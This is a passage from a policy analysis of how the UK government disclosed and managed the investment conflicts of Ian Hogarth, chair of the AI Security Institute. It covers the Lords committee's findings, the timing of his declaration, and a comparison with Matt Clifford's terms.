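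Official advice about James Heappey, a former armed forces minister who became a senior adviser to Helsing, shows why this could matter. The UK government advised that his knowledge of British strategy on defence and AI could give any defence company, including Helsing, an advantage. It considered the risk limited, partly because he had left office more than 15 months earlier. As a minister, Heappey would have known far more about defence plans than Hogarth did, but Hogarth was still in his post.

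The declaration also doesn't show whether DSIT reconsidered its list when the institute turned more openly to security in February 2025. The press release and Munby's letter had both included a promise of regular checks as the taskforce's work developed. According to SC Magazine UK's *AI Safety Institute Takes New Name to Include Security*, the renamed institute would study how criminals could use AI for fraud and child sexual abuse, as well as for cyberattacks and weapons. This brought its work closer to that of Unitary, which detects harmful material online.

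DSIT updated the declaration later that month to record Hogarth's reappointment, but it still listed only the companies in scope for the original taskforce. The declaration does not mention a new check of his holdings, though DSIT may have made one and found no new conflicts. Finding none would fit Hogarth's view that the institute had always focused on security.

It also gives 9 December 2025 as the end of his term, yet the institute's website still named him as chair in June 2026. Two months later, *A troubling rogue AI incident shows why the U.K. AI Security Institute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had disbanded DSIT, the ministry that negotiated the agreement, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. It is unclear whether the Cabinet Office has taken over enforcing the agreement.

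## Was the public told enough, and what did Parliament conclude?

The government told the public too little for most of Hogarth's first term as chair. In June 2023 it promised that he would sell some of his shares, but it published no declaration of his interests until October 2024, 16 months after he started. In between, a House of Lords committee looked into the arrangement and found no suggestion that his investments had affected policy, but it wanted ministers to be more open about conflicts of interest in senior AI posts.

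### What Hogarth and Munby told the Lords

The June 2023 press release named no companies and gave no date by which the government would confirm the sales. Baroness Stowell raised the matter on 12 September, when Hogarth gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which she chaired. She said that conflicts were inevitable when someone came from industry. She then asked how he was managing his own, "particularly the business that is still investing in new technologies", evidently meaning Plural.

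Hogarth said that his record as an active investor had been his greatest worry about the job. He called the steps he had agreed with Munby "reasonably expensive" and said there was "some definite lunacy" in taking an unpaid job and then giving up valuable shares. He was frank about his own shares but did not answer the part of the question about Plural. DSIT did not explain his position at Plural until it published the declaration.

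Stowell thought that publishing the steps would protect Hogarth as much as anybody, and said she might write to the Secretary of State to suggest it. Hogarth welcomed scrutiny but said that the companies were commercial organisations, and that how they were handling the sales was a reason for "waiting until it is all done".

Ten days later Stowell wrote to Munby instead, asking for more information about the steps. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Letter from the Chair to Sarah Munby* (2023) went online the same day. Munby replied on 19 October that the statement she and Hogarth had signed was "commercially sensitive" and that publishing it would be inappropriate. She described the approach in general terms, without naming a company or saying which sales were complete, and offered to meet Stowell to discuss the details.

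The Lords Communications and Digital Committee spoke to Munby in private. It also published Stowell's second letter to Munby on 30 November. Its final report cites that letter in support of more openness from the start, which would help people entering public life to answer questions about their finances "directly and with confidence".

### The committee's findings

In its February 2024 report on large language models, the House of Lords (2024) committee used Hogarth's post to illustrate a wider problem. The government increasingly needed private-sector experts, and many of those leading major projects would "inevitably have significant financial conflicts of interest". The committee was referring to both his own investments and those of his "investment platform".

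The committee viewed Hogarth himself favourably. It saw "no suggestion of a link" between his investments, his appointment and the government's later policy changes. It praised his commitment to public service, acknowledged that it had cost him money, and was reassured by how seriously the government took the issue.

This finding carries some weight, because the peers had questioned Hogarth in public and Munby in private, and may have known more than they could publish. But their inquiry was about language models, and they gave conflicts of interest only eight paragraphs. They did not report checking Hogarth's sales or reviewing the taskforce's decisions. "No suggestion of a link" most naturally means that nobody had produced evidence of one, which is weaker than saying that investigators had looked for a link and ruled it out.

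The committee was more critical of what the government had told the public. DSIT had published too little about the types of steps involved and had set no deadline for confirming that they were complete. The committee warned that even the perception of a conflict could damage confidence in the government's work on AI. It recommended that, for high-profile AI roles, the government publish more about the types of steps being arranged and confirm within six months of the appointment that they were complete.

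The request was modest. The committee accepted that the government had to balance privacy against transparency, and did not ask for the signed statement, the value of Hogarth's shares or the buyers' names. DSIT could have met the second part of the request in one sentence.

In Hogarth's case, the six-month deadline passed in mid-December 2023, about seven weeks before the committee reported. By then DSIT could no longer meet it, but it could have made the statement straight away.

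### The government's reply

Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, sent the government's response in April 2024, and Parliament published it on 2 May. Donelan (2024) agreed that it was important to guard against conflicts of interest. She described an existing rule that required everyone who joined the institute's Research Unit to declare any conflicts so that DSIT could deal with them. In this passage she mentioned neither the six-month statement nor the institute's chair, and she missed the committee's point, which was about what the government told the public, not what staff told the government.

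Stowell (2024) answered the same day. She was disappointed that the government had made no public commitment to stronger safeguards against regulatory capture, and said they needed "to go beyond declaring interests". She wrote that "even an unfounded perception" of close relationships between AI policy and technology leaders could do lasting damage to public trust. She did not repeat the request for a statement within six months.

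On 16 May Donelan replied that the government had brought in technical experts "without compromising our impartiality". She added that the institute was not a regulator and would not decide what the rules should be, but that it would provide "foundational insights" for the government's approach to AI. Its chair could therefore still have some influence over regulation. Donelan made no new promise about disclosure.

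### Why the declaration appeared when it did

Labour won the general election in July 2024, and DSIT began to publish more that autumn. The immediate cause may have been a September freedom of information request about two other people, Matt Clifford and Saul Klein, who held shares in the AI company Faculty and positions in DSIT or its agencies. On 10 October DSIT released part of the information in its *Response* (2024) and published *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024). Four days later DSIT (2024) launched a collection of registers of interests, and on 18 October it added Hogarth's declaration.

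This sequence suggests that questions about Faculty did more to prompt the declaration than the Lords' recommendation did. This is only an inference, because DSIT gave no reason for the timing.

The declaration came ten months after the committee's six-month deadline would have passed, and less than two months before Hogarth's 18-month term ended. In *Appointment of UK AI safety institute's chief due to end in December*, Krupa and Hersey (2024) promptly used the declaration to report when his term would end, and warned that the institute's work could be disrupted.

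DSIT has since replaced the October text with a February 2025 version. It said that update recorded his reappointment, so the original probably already covered the share sales.

UK Parliament's list of the inquiry's publications, *Large language models*, includes another letter from Stowell to Munby, dated 11 days after the declaration appeared. The timing suggests she was responding to the declaration, but the list does not give the letter's subject. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records that on 21 November, the day the inquiry formally ended, she opened a debate on the committee's report.

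### Was the secrecy justified?

DSIT had good reasons to keep some details private. The price of Hogarth's shares could have shown competitors and potential buyers what investors thought a company was worth. A buyer who knew Hogarth had to sell might have bargained harder. Experts with complicated finances might refuse public posts if the government published everything they owned.

These reasons apply much more to prices, buyers and contract terms than to the names of the companies. Hogarth had already told readers of the *Financial Times* that he owned shares in Anthropic. British private companies have to list their shareholders in public filings, although an investor who holds shares through a nominee does not appear by name. DSIT could have named the four in-scope companies in June 2023 and said he would give up his interest in each.

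The argument for secrecy also weakened as Hogarth completed his sales. Because DSIT has not published the dates, outsiders cannot tell whether commercial negotiations lasted most of the 16 months or only the first few weeks. During those 16 months, the government hosted an international AI summit, and the institute agreed to develop safety tests with its American counterpart. The public had no official way to find out whether the chair still owned part of Anthropic.

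The delay was also unfair to Hogarth. If he sold quickly, he had made a financial sacrifice but could not point to any official confirmation of it. On balance, DSIT was entitled to withhold the signed statement, but it should have published a summary sooner.

### His later terms

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lists three terms for Hogarth as chair. The first ended on 11 December 2024, and the second ran from 12 December 2024 to 9 February 2025. The third, under the institute's new name, ran from 10 February to 9 December 2025.

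His position since then is uncertain. In January 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology page still carried the February 2025 version of his declaration, with an end date that had passed. The institute's website listed him as chair in June 2026. Ministers may have extended his term without updating the declaration, or the website may have been out of date.

Later announcements do not settle the matter. When the Cabinet Office appointed Jade Leung as the institute's vice-chair in September 2026, it did not say who the chair was. That November, the institute's directors wrote a public letter to the Prime Minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), but a chair would not necessarily sign such a letter.

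If Hogarth did stay on, the government should have published a new declaration. He was still investing through Plural, and the February 2025 version could not cover anything he or the firm had bought since.

### How Clifford's terms compared

Matt Clifford is a useful comparison because he also came to government from technology investing and dealt with the same ministry. He co-founded Entrepreneur First, a firm that helps people start companies and invests in them. In January 2025 he became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI opportunities. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) gives the conditions of that job in much more detail than the summary of Hogarth's.

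| | Hogarth, from June 2023 | Clifford, from January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those directly related to the taskforce's work; DSIT named four | Those with a significant business in AI, digital skills or computing infrastructure |
| Shares he had to give up | All personal holdings in covered companies | Faculty only |
| Sale price | The value in June 2023 | No more than the value when he signed |
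| Time limit for sales | None published | Six months, after which he and DSIT would decide what to do |
| New investments in covered companies | Plural could invest if he stayed out of the decision | He could make none |
| After leaving the post | Standard rules on jobs after government | Also ten weeks away from Entrepreneur First's investment decisions |
| Other personal shareholdings | Not named | Named |

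Hogarth's terms were stricter about selling, because he agreed to give up his holdings in all four of his in-scope companies, while Clifford could keep dozens of shareholdings, including some in AI companies. Clifford's terms were stricter in most other ways, and his price rule was better designed because it capped the price without protecting him from a fall in value.

The men's different jobs partly explain the difference in scope. Clifford advised on how to expand the whole AI industry, so almost any AI company might gain from his work, whereas Hogarth's institute studied the risks of the most advanced models. If DSIT had applied Clifford's broader definition to Hogarth, it would probably have had to include Unitary and Helsing among his covered companies, and perhaps Oriole Networks.

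The comparison also weakens the case for keeping Hogarth's other shareholdings secret. DSIT listed 40 direct investments for Clifford. They included Faculty, which he had sold, and Helsing and Phasecraft, which both also have links to Hogarth. Clifford had also invested in a fund called Plural Platform. If DSIT could reveal that Clifford owned shares in Helsing, it is hard to see what commercial harm would come from saying whether Hogarth did.

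Democracy for Sale reported in *Revealed* that DSIT had at first refused to publish a full list of Clifford's interests. A freedom of information request then uncovered investments in nearly 500 technology companies, 449 of them through Entrepreneur First.

DSIT confirmed the Faculty sale on 24 February 2025, when it updated Clifford's declaration. This was six weeks after he became an adviser, well within the Lords' six months, but almost 19 months after he began holding other government AI roles in August 2023.

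### When staying out of decisions is not enough

Clifford's move to Anthropic in September 2026 created a more direct conflict of interest. The Stack reported that he would lead the company's work with governments outside North America while remaining chair of Aria. The ministry responsible for Aria had formally reviewed the plan and agreed safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

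On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the dual role "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford resigned three days later, but Times Higher Education reported that he had agreed to stay until 6 November while ministers looked for a successor. In the Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked the government to publish its assessment of the conflict and to say whether it would review its rules on moves between public posts and technology companies.

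Onwurah had asked the government whether a conflict of interest could ever be "too significant to be managed through recusal" (staying out of particular decisions). Her question is also a good test of Hogarth's arrangement.

DSIT was right to require him to sell his Anthropic shares, because recusal would not have worked. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a chair who left the room whenever Anthropic came up would have missed much of the institute's work. He would also have had a financial interest in how the institute treated Anthropic's competitors.

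DSIT relied mainly on recusal to manage Hogarth's possible conflicts of interest at Plural. This was reasonable for companies directly within the institute's scope, since Plural invests in many other fields and he would rarely have had to recuse himself. But the recusal did not cover AI start-ups that DSIT had classed as out of scope, even though his inside knowledge of unreleased models could also be valuable there.

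Clifford's 2025 terms dealt with this by banning new AI investments. The same ban would have been harder for Hogarth to accept, because investing was his full-time job and the government was not paying him to be chair, and he might have turned the post down. DSIT could have set a less strict condition, such as keeping him out of all Plural's decisions about AI companies while he was chair and for a few months afterwards. His partners could still have invested in those companies.
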